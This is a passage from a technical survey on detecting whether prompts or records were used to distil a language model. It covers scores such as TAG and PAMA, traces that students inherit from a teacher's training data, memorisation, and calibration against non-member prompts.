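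TAG can therefore separate members from non-members only if the cross-prompt terms are comparable for both groups. Drawing both groups at random from the same collection makes these terms similar on average, but they still vary from prompt to prompt. The condition is hardest to meet when all the prompts train one skill, and PAMA did little better than guessing on simple additions.

Two prompts may also have similar gradients because they share an answer format, even if their subjects differ. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, four lettered options and JSON. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same kind of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while gradients from the same benchmark in different kinds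 of format had a similarity of about zero. These gradients came from supervised fine-tuning, so the figures may not carry over to distillation. If the pattern does carry over, an auditor needs non-members that match the members in answer format as well as in subject. Otherwise, a multiple-choice question could score highly just because the training set contained many multiple-choice questions.

The equation also covers only one step from the earlier checkpoint, whereas a real run takes many, and the gradients change as the student does. Some evidence suggests that the early direction remains a reasonable guide. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, found that the main directions of the weight changes were close to their final ones by the first checkpoint they measured. Restricting further training to 16 directions per weight matrix, chosen early in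 the run, did not hurt the student's performance. This may also cause a problem for an auditor, because the cross-prompt terms will tend to be large if many prompts push the weights in the same few directions.

Yang and colleagues checked the argument on completed runs using the students' weights, which their auditor would not have. They projected the total weight change onto $-g_x$ for matched members and non-members. Members had higher values in all three model families tested (p < 0.001 for each). This is good evidence that the groups differ, but the two distributions may still overlap a great deal.

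### Replacing the gradient with two KL values

To get rid of the gradients, Yang and colleagues draw a straight line from the earlier checkpoint's weights to the later checkpoint's. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the difference between the two sets of weights, and let $\alpha$ run from 0 at the earlier checkpoint to 1 at the later one. At each point on the line, the teacher loss on $x$ falls at the rate

$$q_x(\alpha) = -\nabla D_x(\theta_{\text{earlier}} + \alpha\,\Delta\theta) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

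At $\alpha = 0$ this is the projection from the previous argument. Adding up the rates along the line gives the total fall in the loss, just as adding up speed over time gives distance:

$$\int_0^1 q_x(\alpha)\,d\alpha = D_x(\theta_{\text{earlier}}) - D_x(\theta_{\text{later}}) = \mathrm{TAG}(x)$$

This is exact even though training did not follow a straight line, because the fall depends only on the two endpoints. The auditor therefore needs just two loss values for each prompt, which take the following steps to compute:

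1. Sample ten responses from the earlier checkpoint, each at most 128 tokens long.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint and the teacher over the same responses, recording each model's next-token probabilities.
3. At every position, compute each checkpoint's KL divergence from the teacher and subtract the later value from the earlier one.
4. Average over positions, and then over responses.

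Student Drift uses responses from the later checkpoint, but TAG uses responses from the earlier one because the first training step acts on that kind of text. The text should also be the same for both checkpoints. If each wrote its own responses, the difference in loss could come from the text instead of the student's probabilities.

TAG is the average of $q_x$ over the line, so it can differ from the value of $q_x$ at the start. For example, if a model has one weight and a loss of $(\theta - 1)^2$, and training moves the weight from 0 to 2.5, the slope at the start predicts that the loss will fall by 5. Instead, the loss rises from 1 to 2.25 because the weight overshoots the minimum. The projection is therefore positive, while TAG is negative.

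Yang and colleagues found that TAG and the gradient projection had the same sign on 88% of prompts. This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the two rank prompts in the same order, and the AUC depends on the ranking. Much of the agreement could also arise because distillation usually moves the student toward the teacher. If both measures were positive on 90% of prompts and otherwise unrelated, they would still agree on 82%.

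TAG also can't exceed the student's initial divergence from the teacher, so a member on which the student already resembled the teacher will score low. How much of that divergence training removes depends on the teacher. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran on-policy distillation for 200 updates. The loss fell by 25.1% on average when the teacher had more parameters than the student, and by 96.2% when the teacher was a copy of the student that had received further reinforcement learning. If a student stops approaching its teacher early, TAG has less gain to detect.

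### The remaining gap is a weaker signal

An auditor without the student's pre-distillation checkpoint could still measure the student's divergence from the teacher after training, but a low divergence may only mean that the prompt was easy. Suppose distillation reduces the divergence from 1.00 to 0.60 on a hard member prompt and from 0.30 to 0.25 on an easy non-member prompt. The student ends up closer to the teacher on the non-member prompt, but the divergence falls more on the member prompt (0.40 compared with 0.05). Subtracting the final divergence from the earlier one therefore corrects for part of the difference in prompt difficulty.

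OP-Print, the attack on self-distilled students, relies on the remaining gap. When Li and Wang averaged that gap over all tokens, they got AUCs between 0.556 and 0.580. They got AUCs between 0.548 and 0.571 for a second form of self-distillation, which rewards the student for tokens the teacher prefers. Self-distillation also leaked less than ordinary distillation in Lu and colleagues' experiments, so the lack of an earlier checkpoint may explain only part of these low AUCs.

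Li and Wang found that the gap was largest where the student was uncertain about the next token, and that position in the response mattered much less. In all six of their comparisons, taking the largest divergence in each response gave a higher AUC than averaging the divergences. TAG averages over every position, so it may dilute its signal in the same way.

### The entropy score

Yang and colleagues add a companion score, Teacher-Aligned Entropy Gain (TAEG). It measures whether the student's uncertainty became more like the teacher's. With $H$ as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, the score at one position is

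$$|H_{\text{earlier}} - H_T| - |H_{\text{later}} - H_T|$$

The auditor averages each of the two gaps over the same responses as for TAG. In the opening example, the earlier checkpoint has an entropy of 0.693 and the teacher 0.325, a gap of 0.368. If the student's probabilities move to 0.8 and 0.2, its entropy falls to 0.500 and the gap to 0.175, a gain of 0.193. Moving to 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same gain, because entropy doesn't depend on which token has the higher probability. The score therefore makes sense only as an addition to TAG.

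*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some independent support. It tracked the entropy gap in two runs with the same student and different teachers. The gap narrowed steadily in the run that improved the student and barely changed in the run that failed. This makes the score a plausible sign of successful distillation, though the comparison did not separate members from non-members.

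### Combining five features

PAMA feeds five features into a logistic regression: the zlib and Min-K% scores with the earlier checkpoint's values subtracted, Student Drift, TAG and TAEG. The regression first standardises each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then computes

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_5 f_5 + b)}}$$

where $f_1$ to $f_5$ are the standardised features. Fitting on labelled prompts sets the weights $w_1$ to $w_5$ and the constant $b$. A higher $p(x)$ is stronger evidence of membership.

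The labelled set had 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Yang and colleagues divided it into five parts, fitted the regression on four and scored the fifth. They repeated this until every prompt had a score from a regression fitted without its label. They ran the whole procedure five times with different random divisions and averaged the results.

### What each signal adds on MATH

PAMA's MATH results come from the three students used to test Student Drift. These students trained on 1,000 prompts for ten passes, with responses of at most 128 tokens, a LoRA rank of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0001. They had 1.8 to 4 billion parameters, and their teachers, from the same model families, had 7 to 14 billion.

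On MATH, PAMA's AUC ranged from 0.791 to 0.941 across the three families and two kinds of teacher access. The results for the Qwen student, with the teacher's full probabilities available, show how much each signal contributed:

| Features in the regression | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two confidence scores | 0.727 | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| With Student Drift | 0.772 | 24.0% | 4.4% |
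| With TAG as well | 0.879 | 33.0% | 18.6% |
| With TAEG as well | 0.894 | 43.8% | 24.4% |

TAG raised the AUC by 0.107, more than twice as much as Student Drift did. This supports the idea that the direction of the change carries information that its size doesn't. TAEG added little to the AUC but raised the TPR at a 1% FPR by almost 11 percentage points. The figures in the last column are much less certain, because an FPR of 0.1% allows only one false positive among 1,000 non-members.

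The order of the rows affects how much credit each signal gets. Student Drift and TAG both depend on the change between checkpoints, so some of the improvement in the second row might have been credited to TAG if Yang and colleagues had added it first. The table doesn't show how well TAG would work alone.

It is also unclear whether TAG would make comparing checkpoints effective on the students that Lu and colleagues attacked. DIBA did little better than guessing on those students, and their comparison did not include TAG. TAG still uses the earlier checkpoint as its baseline, so it also counts the student's progress from training on other prompts. In principle, an auditor could train reference models without the candidate and subtract their average TAG, but this would require the extra training that PAMA avoids.

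### Other prompts and losses

Yang and colleagues repeated the audit on three more collections, and on MATH with two other distillation losses. All results are for the Qwen student. "Top 10" means the teacher returned only its ten most probable tokens at each position.

| Prompts and loss | AUC, full access | AUC, top 10 | TPR at 1% FPR, full access | TPR at 1% FPR, top 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
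| Science and technology questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.810 | 0.872 | 13.2% | 38.0% |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 0.821 | 0.769 | 17.3% | 26.2% |
| Instructions with several constraints (MulDimIF) | 0.813 | 0.773 | 20.6% | 30.2% |
| MATH, forward KL | 0.812 | 0.865 | 20.2% | 30.2% |
| MATH, Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.780 | 0.824 | 25.8% | 23.4% |

The signal is not limited to mathematics or reverse KL, but it is weaker than in the main Qwen experiment, where full access gave an AUC of 0.894.

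Part of the drop in the last two rows may come from a mismatch between the training loss and the audit. TAG, as defined above, measures progress in reverse KL. A student can reduce forward KL, or Jensen–Shannon divergence (the average of each model's KL divergence from the midpoint between the two), without reducing reverse KL by the same amount.

### Working with the teacher's ten most probable tokens

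When the teacher returns only its top tokens, PAMA puts all the others into one group. The auditor finds the group's probability by subtracting the visible tokens' total probability from one. The auditor then groups the tokens the same way for both student checkpoints and computes the KL divergences and entropies over the visible tokens plus the group.

Suppose there are four tokens and the teacher returns the top two:

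| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Student | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The full KL divergence of the student from the teacher is 0.188, and most of it comes from D. Grouping C and D gives the teacher probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and the student 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, for a divergence of 0.047. If the auditor dropped C and D and rescaled A and B to add up to 1, the divergence would be only 0.004, because this would discard the extra probability that the student puts outside the teacher's top tokens, which grouping preserves.

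Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, use the same grouping to train students. They prove that the grouped divergence equals the full divergence minus the mismatch within the group, weighted by the student's probability for the group, so it never exceeds the full divergence. The grouped TAG, however, can be larger or smaller than the full TAG, because TAG subtracts one divergence from another and grouping may shrink either of them more.

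The auditor with less information does better in three of the five AUC comparisons above. Yang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the teacher's many improbable tokens add noise. In the example, a token with a teacher probability of 0.02 dominates the full divergence, and a real vocabulary has thousands of improbable tokens. If changes in their probabilities have little to do with which prompts the student trained on, grouping these tokens removes noise from the score.

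Training experiments fit this explanation. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the tokens that appeared in both models' top 16 held 97% to 99% of the probability, and training on those shared tokens alone worked nearly as well as training on the student's whole top 16. Zhao and colleagues also found that top-16 and full-vocabulary training gave closely matching results on one mathematics student. Most of the change from distillation therefore seems to occur among a few probable tokens. However, *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that removing the remaining tokens from the training loss made students worse, although those tokens contributed little to the total divergence.

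Noise alone can't explain these results, because full access gave a higher AUC than top-10 access on the programming and instruction prompts. Top-10 access still had the higher TPR at a 1% FPR on both, so an auditor who mainly wants to avoid false accusations might prefer it for those prompts too. On MATH, performance improved as the number of visible tokens rose to 10 and hardly changed at 15.

### Surrogate teachers

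An auditor who can't query the original teacher can measure movement toward a similar model instead. Yang and colleagues tried a general-purpose model from the student's family and generation, with the same vocabulary and prompt format as the student but different weights from the true teacher. They report that PAMA remained effective on Qwen and Gemma, though its advantage over measuring drift alone was smaller. The true teacher gave better results under every training loss they tried.

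A surrogate has to match the teacher's confidence fairly closely, even when both prefer the same token. In the opening example, the student moved from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, and its TAG toward the true teacher was 0.466. With a surrogate that assigns 0.7 and 0.3, TAG falls to 0.061. With one that assigns 0.6 and 0.4, it is −0.071, because the student has moved past the surrogate toward the teacher.

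A public model from the same family as the teacher may often be close enough to serve as a surrogate. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports another experiment in which two teachers from the same family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, brought a student to almost the same performance. The paper infers that the teachers' next-token probabilities were nearly identical on the student's text. But the student had started as a copy of the smaller teacher and then gone through reinforcement learning, and distillation erased the gains from that training. Further training can thus change a model's probabilities considerably, so a public model may be a poor surrogate for a teacher that a developer has specialised in private.

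A company auditing a student that it suspects of copying its model has the true teacher, but it faces a different problem if the two models tokenize text differently. TAG then can't be computed without some way of matching the two vocabularies, because the KL divergence compares probabilities token by token.

### The need for labelled members

PAMA's strongest assumption is that the auditor already has confirmed members from the run under audit. In the experiments, the student trained on 1,000 prompts and the labelled set contained 1,000 members, apparently the same prompts. If so, each regression learned from 80% of the student's training prompts before it scored the remaining 20%.

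Getting any labelled members is probably a bigger problem than getting enough of them. The regression fits only six parameters, so it should need far fewer than 800 members. A data owner who had licensed some prompts to the developer for that run would have a few. A provider could also supply them, but one willing to disclose most of its training set could usually disclose the rest.

An audit could still check whether such a disclosure is complete, but the provider might disclose only mathematics prompts and leave out a whole category, such as a competitor's private programming tasks. The audit would then fit the regression on one kind of prompt and apply it to another, for which the cross-prompt terms may be quite different.

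An auditor without labelled members could use TAG alone. The gradient argument predicts that members will have higher values, so no labels are needed to choose the direction. DIBA's divergence feature would need them, since its direction varied between models. An auditor using only TAG would still need known non-members to set a threshold, and would lose whatever the other four features contribute.

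The other option is to train a substitute student on known prompts, fit the regression on that student and apply it to the real student. Liu and colleagues tested this approach with DIBA on models trained with RLVR. A classifier fitted on one model size usually worked on the other when the training algorithm was the same. It did much worse when the algorithm differed, especially at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

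They also fitted classifiers on different sets of prompts, using a single substitute model. Classifiers fitted on data where members and non-members were hard to separate transferred fairly well to easier data, but transfer from easier to harder data was unreliable. An auditor who doesn't know how strong the signal will be should therefore fit the classifier on hard cases. Yang and colleagues fitted and tested PAMA on the same run, so its performance after such a transfer is unknown. Transferring PAMA would require much of the knowledge that Leaky does, including the teacher and a good guess at the training settings, though it might need only one extra training run instead of eight.

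## Traces inherited from the teacher's own training data

A student can carry traces of records that only its teacher trained on. In the cleanest test with language models, attacks on students detected the teacher's private records with AUCs of up to 0.83, within the range PAMA achieved on prompts the students had trained on themselves. A high score from the student alone therefore doesn't show which of the two models trained on the candidate. Comparing the student with reference models distilled from the same teacher can distinguish the two cases, but comparing it with its own earlier checkpoint usually can't.

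### How a student reveals data it never saw

Several researchers had proposed distillation as a way to protect private data. A hospital, for example, could train a teacher on patient records, distil it on public inputs and release only the student. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, mostly on small classifiers. For CIFAR-10, they trained teachers on 30,000 pictures and students on 14,725 others, using the teacher's predicted probabilities as the students' labels. They first removed near-duplicates so that the two sets shared no pictures.

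They adapted LiRA in two ways:

- Transfer LiRA: the attacker trains many teachers, some with the candidate and some without, and learns how confident each group is about it. The attacker then applies the same test directly to the student.
- End-to-End LiRA: the attacker also distils each of these teachers into a student and compares the students instead. This requires the student's training inputs, but it accounts for the information that distillation loses.

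Distillation lowered the attack's average accuracy but protected some records much less than others. For 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. Records that were easy to detect in the teacher also tended to be easy to detect in the student. In principle, the student can't reveal more about these records than the teacher does, because everything it learned about them came through the teacher's predictions.

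To find out how those predictions carry the information, Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that never runs any model on the candidate itself:

1. Train 4,000 teachers, some with the candidate and some without.
2. Record their predictions on the student's training pictures.
3. For each of these pictures, compare how strongly the two groups favour the candidate's label, and keep the pictures with the largest differences.
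4. Look at the audited teacher's predictions on those pictures, compute a likelihood ratio for each, and multiply the ratios.

An attacker could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a picture of a red parrot, labelled "bird", from the teacher's predictions on ten other pictures. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher more likely to mistake them for birds. A student that learns from these predictions picks up the same mistake. The parrot was unusually exposed, however. Across all of CIFAR-10, the attack identified only 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

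The student's own training set was also exposed. Jagielski and colleagues found that attacks on it were weaker when the attacker knew less about the teacher, but even an attacker who had to train a substitute teacher on similar data identified up to 1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They point out that a model's owner could use such an attack to link queries the model received to a suspected copy. The copy could also carry traces of the owner's training data, which would complicate that use.

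### Private teacher data in language models

In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), who did not develop TPD, repeated the test with language models. They randomly split 11,000 examples from Dolly, a set of instructions and responses written by Databricks employees, into two halves. The teacher trained on one half, and distillation used only the other. They then tested whether attacks could distinguish 1,000 records in the teacher's half from 1,000 that neither model had trained on. Because the split was random and the two halves shared little text, a positive result is good evidence that the trace came through the teacher.

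The teachers leaked heavily. An attack using only the model's loss reached AUCs of 0.97 on GPT-2 XL, 0.94 on OPT-2.7B and 0.88 on Llama 2 7B. Their students leaked less. Averaged over six distillation methods and seven attacks, the AUC was 0.61 for the largest GPT-2 student and 0.58 for the smallest. The strongest attacks subtracted the loss of another model, either an unrelated public model or the pretrained teacher before it was trained on the private half. One of these attacks reached the AUC of 0.83 on an OPT student with 1.3 billion parameters.

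The inherited signal was faint at strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacks identified on average about 1.6% of the private records from GPT-2 students and 1.8% from OPT students. An attacker could learn something about a large group of records but very little about any single one. The teachers were also heavily exposed to begin with, so a large commercial teacher that saw a record once would probably pass on less.

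Leakage also depends on how the student is trained. Zhang and colleagues found that it was highest with forward KL and lowest with reverse KL. Replacing the public responses with text that the student wrote during training increased leakage, raising the AUC from 0.69 to 0.76 on the largest GPT-2 student and from 0.76 to 0.83 on the largest OPT student. On-policy distillation uses the student's own text and often reverse KL, so it is unclear from these results whether it leaks more or less than other methods.

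### A comparison of published teachers and students

*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) used three attacks to compare 12 existing teacher–student pairs from the BERT, GPT-2, Llama and Gemma families. It found no consistent difference in overall attack accuracy between teachers and students. Ten differences were statistically significant, and the teacher was harder to attack in seven of them. The paper concluded that teachers protect their training data better than students do.

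The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because they chose the thresholds at random. Their breakdown for one pair, under the plain loss attack, implies these rates:

| Model | Members flagged | Non-members flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (teacher) | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (student) | 77% | 73% |

The attack catches more members on the student because it flags more of everything. It barely separates the two groups on either model.

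For BERT, the members came from a collection of books and the non-members from a much later set of instructions. The loss attack was right only 10% of the time on the teacher, so reversing every answer would have made it right 90% of the time. It was probably distinguishing the two kinds of text instead of detecting membership. Cui and colleagues also count all of the teacher's training data as the student's by definition, so their comparison can't show which model a trace came from.

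### How much text distilled models repeat

A model that can recite a text has memorised it, which is a stronger condition than membership. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 exactly. They compared three models trained on the same million web texts: a teacher, a student distilled on the teacher's full probabilities, and a conventionally fine-tuned baseline of the student's size.

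| Share of texts memorised | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
| Baseline | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| Student | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

Distillation more than halved the share of memorised texts in every model family. The students also predicted new text better than the baselines did, so they hadn't simply learned less. Borkar and colleagues attribute the drop to the training loss. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a small model to be confident about the exact next token even when it can't predict that token well, whereas a distilled student can remain uncertain.

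Most of the texts the students still memorised were easy to memorise. For Pythia, the student memorised 706 texts, and the teacher and the baseline had also memorised 676 of them. These texts compressed well and had low perplexity. A classifier given only the compressed size and the teacher's perplexity predicted which texts the student would memorise with an AUC above 0.999. The easy texts differed between model families, and the Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 baselines had no easy texts in common.

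The Pythia teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the baseline had not, and the student had memorised only 18 of them. The student had also trained on all of these texts, so the experiment measures how distillation changes memorisation of shared data and can't show what a student inherits from data it never saw. The pattern was less clear in other model families. Texts that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not made up 13% of the OLMo-2 student's memorised texts and 27% of the Qwen-3 student's, compared with under 3% for Pythia.

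### When the teacher writes out its training data

Students can inherit traces more directly through fixed-response distillation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if the teacher recites part of its training data in a response, that text becomes part of the student's training set. Borkar and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a second Pythia student on text the teacher had written. Its overall memorisation rate was the same 0.07%, but it had memorised 50 of the texts that the teacher had memorised but the baseline had not, compared with 18 for the first student. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on the teacher's responses also leaked more than the other methods at low false positive rates.

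Translation models show a larger effect. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained students on teachers' translations and baselines of the same size on the original human translations. The teachers reproduced only 18.4% of the human translations exactly, so the students saw only that share of them. The students still reproduced 3.4% more of the human translations than the baselines did.

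That increase could partly reflect translation skill, because a better translator matches a human translation by chance more often. Under a stricter test, a reproduced translation counted as memorised only if the model still produced it when given at most three quarters of the source sentence. The students' rate on this test was 57% higher than the baselines'.

This result is the opposite of Borkar and colleagues' finding that students memorise less than baselines. A likely reason for the difference is that the translation teachers passed on more original text. They reproduced 18.4% of their targets, while the Pythia teacher reproduced 0.33% of the continuations in the memorisation test. The tasks and models also differ, so this explanation is uncertain. The distillation loss can't explain the difference, since Borkar and colleagues' second student also trained on text written by its teacher.

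### Membership without repetition

A student can reveal that a record was in its teacher's training data without repeating the record. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) examined synthetic text from language models trained with or without specific artificial records. The median four-word sequence from these records never appeared in the synthetic text in either case. An attack could still infer membership from the text, probably because the record slightly changed how often words appeared together. A student trained on this kind of text could learn the same small changes.

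Zhang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of leak were strongest on different tasks. Membership was easiest to detect in creative writing, general questions and brainstorming, with AUCs close to 0.90. The AUC was below 0.60 for classification and for questions about a supplied passage, but students reproduced the teacher's training responses most often on these two tasks. Responses to these tasks are often short or copied from the prompt, so a student could probably produce many of them without retaining anything about the record. Open-ended responses are harder to reproduce word for word, but they can contain more small traces of the training data.

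Raising the distillation temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities before the student learns from them. Borkar and colleagues found that this reduced verbatim memorisation, whereas Jagielski and colleagues found that it made membership somewhat easier to detect. One possible explanation is that a flatter target trains the student to give the exact next token less probability, but reveals more about the relative probabilities the teacher gives the other tokens. However, the experiments also used different models and data. Evidence that a student rarely reproduces its training data verbatim therefore doesn't show that membership is hidden.

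### Telling the two sources apart

An example with invented numbers shows the problem for an audit. Suppose an auditor measures the average log-probability of a student's response to a prompt, and the result depends on which models trained on that prompt:

| | Student did not train on it | Student trained on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher did not train on it | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| Teacher trained on it | −1.3 | −0.9 |

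An auditor who observes −1.3 can't tell whether the student or the teacher trained on the prompt. TPD and other scores computed from the student alone have the same limitation.

If the student's earlier checkpoint scores −2.0, the improvement is 0.7 in both of the ambiguous cases, so the comparison doesn't distinguish them. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's score removes the effect of what the student learned before the run, such as prompts from its own pretraining data. But the student usually acquires the teacher's traces during the run under audit, along with everything else it learns from the teacher. The earlier checkpoint would contain those traces only if the developer had already distilled the same teacher, or a related one, into the student.

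Teacher alignment gain may be affected in the same way. If the teacher trained on a prompt, it may be unusually confident about the response, and training the student on other prompts can move it toward that confidence. In Yang and colleagues' equation, this movement belongs to the cross-prompt term, which is also present for non-members. When members and non-members come at random from one collection, the teacher is equally likely to have seen either group, so its training data shouldn't create a difference between them. It can create one if an auditor compares prompts that the teacher saw with prompts that it did not.

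Reference models help because the auditor can distill them from the same teacher and leave out only the candidate prompt. If the teacher trained on the prompt and the student did not, the reference models also inherit the trace and score about −1.3, so the difference is close to zero. If only the student trained on it, the reference models score about −1.8 and the difference is 0.5. If both the teacher and the student trained on it, the difference is still 0.4. The attacker in Lu and colleagues' experiments can make this comparison because it has access to the actual teacher. If the reference models came from a different teacher that was not trained on the prompt, they would score about −1.8 in every case, and the inherited trace would again look like membership.

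To test instead whether a trace came from the teacher, a researcher can change what the teacher trained on and keep the rest of the procedure the same. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, did this with GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. One teacher trained on a set that included the test questions, and a clean teacher did not. Both then wrote number sequences or responses to ordinary instructions, on which Qwen3-0.6B students trained. These are the students' scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the benchmark:

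| Student's training text | Before distillation | Clean teacher | Teacher trained on GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number sequences | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| Responses to ordinary instructions | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |

More than half of the gain from number sequences also appeared with the clean teacher. Without that comparison, the whole gain would look like leaked benchmark knowledge. The remaining 1.5 percentage points amount to three of the 198 questions, and Mansurov and colleagues trained most of their students only once, so chance could easily explain this difference. The five-point difference with ordinary instructions is more convincing, but is still only ten questions. If the effect is real, removing test questions from a distillation set would not fully protect a benchmark, because the teacher can pass on an advantage through unrelated text.

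A company that suspects a competitor of distilling its model can check its own training records and exclude any candidate prompt that the teacher was trained on, or test only prompts it received after the teacher's training ended. Either method is simpler than training more models. Both remove the company's own model as an alternative explanation, but they don't rule out other sources, such as a second teacher. An outside auditor usually can't see the teacher's training data, so it would need the teacher developer's cooperation or prompts that are demonstrably newer than the teacher.

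## Calibration against non-members and the meaning of a positive result

An auditor who tests only prompts newer than the teacher still has to decide how high a score must be to count as evidence of membership. Auditors usually score prompts that the developer did not use and set the threshold near the top of those scores. This works only if the unused prompts resemble the prompts being tested. Most of the pools of unused prompts in the distillation and RLVR studies are also too small to support the lowest false positive rates those studies report. Some researchers doubt that a membership score can prove that a developer trained on a particular text.

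### From a score to a decision

A calibrated test goes like this:

1. The auditor collects prompts that the developer did not use and computes the membership score for each.
2. The auditor chooses an acceptable FPR, such as 1%, and sets the threshold so that this share of the unused prompts scores above it.
3. The auditor scores the candidate and flags it if its score is above the threshold.

PAMA's labelled reference set includes such unused prompts, along with known members.

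The auditor can also report how unusual a single candidate is. If $b$ of $n$ unused prompts score at least as high as the candidate, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

If three of 1,000 unused prompts match or beat the candidate's score, the p-value is about 0.4%. An unused candidate from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,001 prompts, so it gets a p-value this low about 0.4% of the time. With $n$ unused prompts, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which is about 0.1% for 1,000 prompts.

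A threshold taken from a textbook distribution cannot replace one calibrated on real non-members. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues also tried a standardised score, which divides a document's average lead over the reference model by the standard error of that lead. If non-members' scores followed a standard normal distribution, a cutoff of 2.33 would flag 1% of them. The cutoff actually flagged 48%, because the training run had also raised the probability of similar documents it did not include.

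### Matching the unused prompts to the candidates

Any systematic difference between members and non-members can look like membership. The best-known failure involved dates. In WikiMIA, the Wikipedia benchmark on which Min-K% did well, the members are years older than the non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Das and colleagues trained a classifier on this benchmark using only word counts, with no access to the language model. The classifier identified 94.7% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack published on the same benchmark.

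Removing duplicates can also make members differ from non-members. Suppose a text collection contains two rare, nearly identical documents. Deduplication keeps only one if both are in the training set, but it keeps both if they are in the validation set, because the benchmark's makers compare validation texts only with training texts. Wang and colleagues cite a word-counting classifier that reached AUCs of up to 0.86 on benchmark splits made this way. A prompt owner could make the same mistake by comparing a developer's deduplicated prompts with a raw list.

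The topic of the non-members matters because training on some documents also raises the probability a model assigns to similar ones. Papers from arXiv made up about 90% of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted. The insertions raised the log-probability per token of unused arXiv papers by 0.042, but that of unused StackExchange posts by only 0.007. When the researchers compared sets of 13 unused arXiv papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

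The same experiment accidentally tested the effect of format. In one group of pairs, the members were papers converted from LaTeX and the non-members were papers converted from PDF. A model trained on neither set separated them with an AUC of 0.84. When Banaei and colleagues rescored both sets in a single format, the AUC fell to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF. Mathematics prompts could cause the same problem if an owner kept some in LaTeX and others in plain text.

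Difficulty is harder to match because it depends on the model. Liu and colleagues found that DIBA's false positives were typically easy prompts that the earlier checkpoint already solved often. If the non-members were harder than the candidates, fewer of these errors would appear during calibration and the threshold would be too low. Lu and colleagues balanced the members and non-members in their programming records by source, problem length and whether the problem specified a function name, and matched the available difficulty labels. The zlib results suggest that a small difference remained between the two groups.

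Even a good match on all these properties may not be close enough to identify an exact record. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that when attacks correctly identified a member, they often also flagged similar records that the developer had not used. They imagine an auditor presenting such an attack in court and the accused company responding by running it on those similar records. They conclude that the attacks can identify a memorised group of similar records but can't reliably tell which one the developer used. For a distillation prompt, the fairest comparison would therefore include unused prompts of the same type, such as the same algebra exercise with different numbers.

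Auditors can check whether members and non-members are well matched by training a classifier on the text alone, as Das and colleagues did, or by running the membership score on the earlier checkpoint, which has not yet trained on the members. If either method separates the groups, the prompts themselves differ. If the text classifier fails to separate them, that is weaker evidence of a good match, since word counts may miss a difference in difficulty.

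### Data from before and after a checkpoint

Wang and colleagues' CheckMIABench draws both members and non-members from a model's pretraining data. It runs the attacks on a checkpoint from the first pass over the data, using texts the model was trained on before that checkpoint as members and texts it was trained on afterwards as non-members. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so both sets come from the same mixture.

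For Pythia, a family of open models, they used the checkpoint at step 97,000 and took non-members from the next 1,500 steps, which nearly completed the first pass through the training data. Classifiers with no access to the model had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, so this split passes the check that WikiMIA fails. Six published attacks, including loss, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and the zlib ratio, were also close to chance, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 across five model sizes. On OLMo 7B, the best attack reached 0.521.

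Each AUC comes from 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and has a standard error of about 0.013. The benchmark could therefore miss an AUC of 0.52, which Banaei and colleagues could detect with 4,832 pairs. But an AUC that low would be of little use to an auditor.

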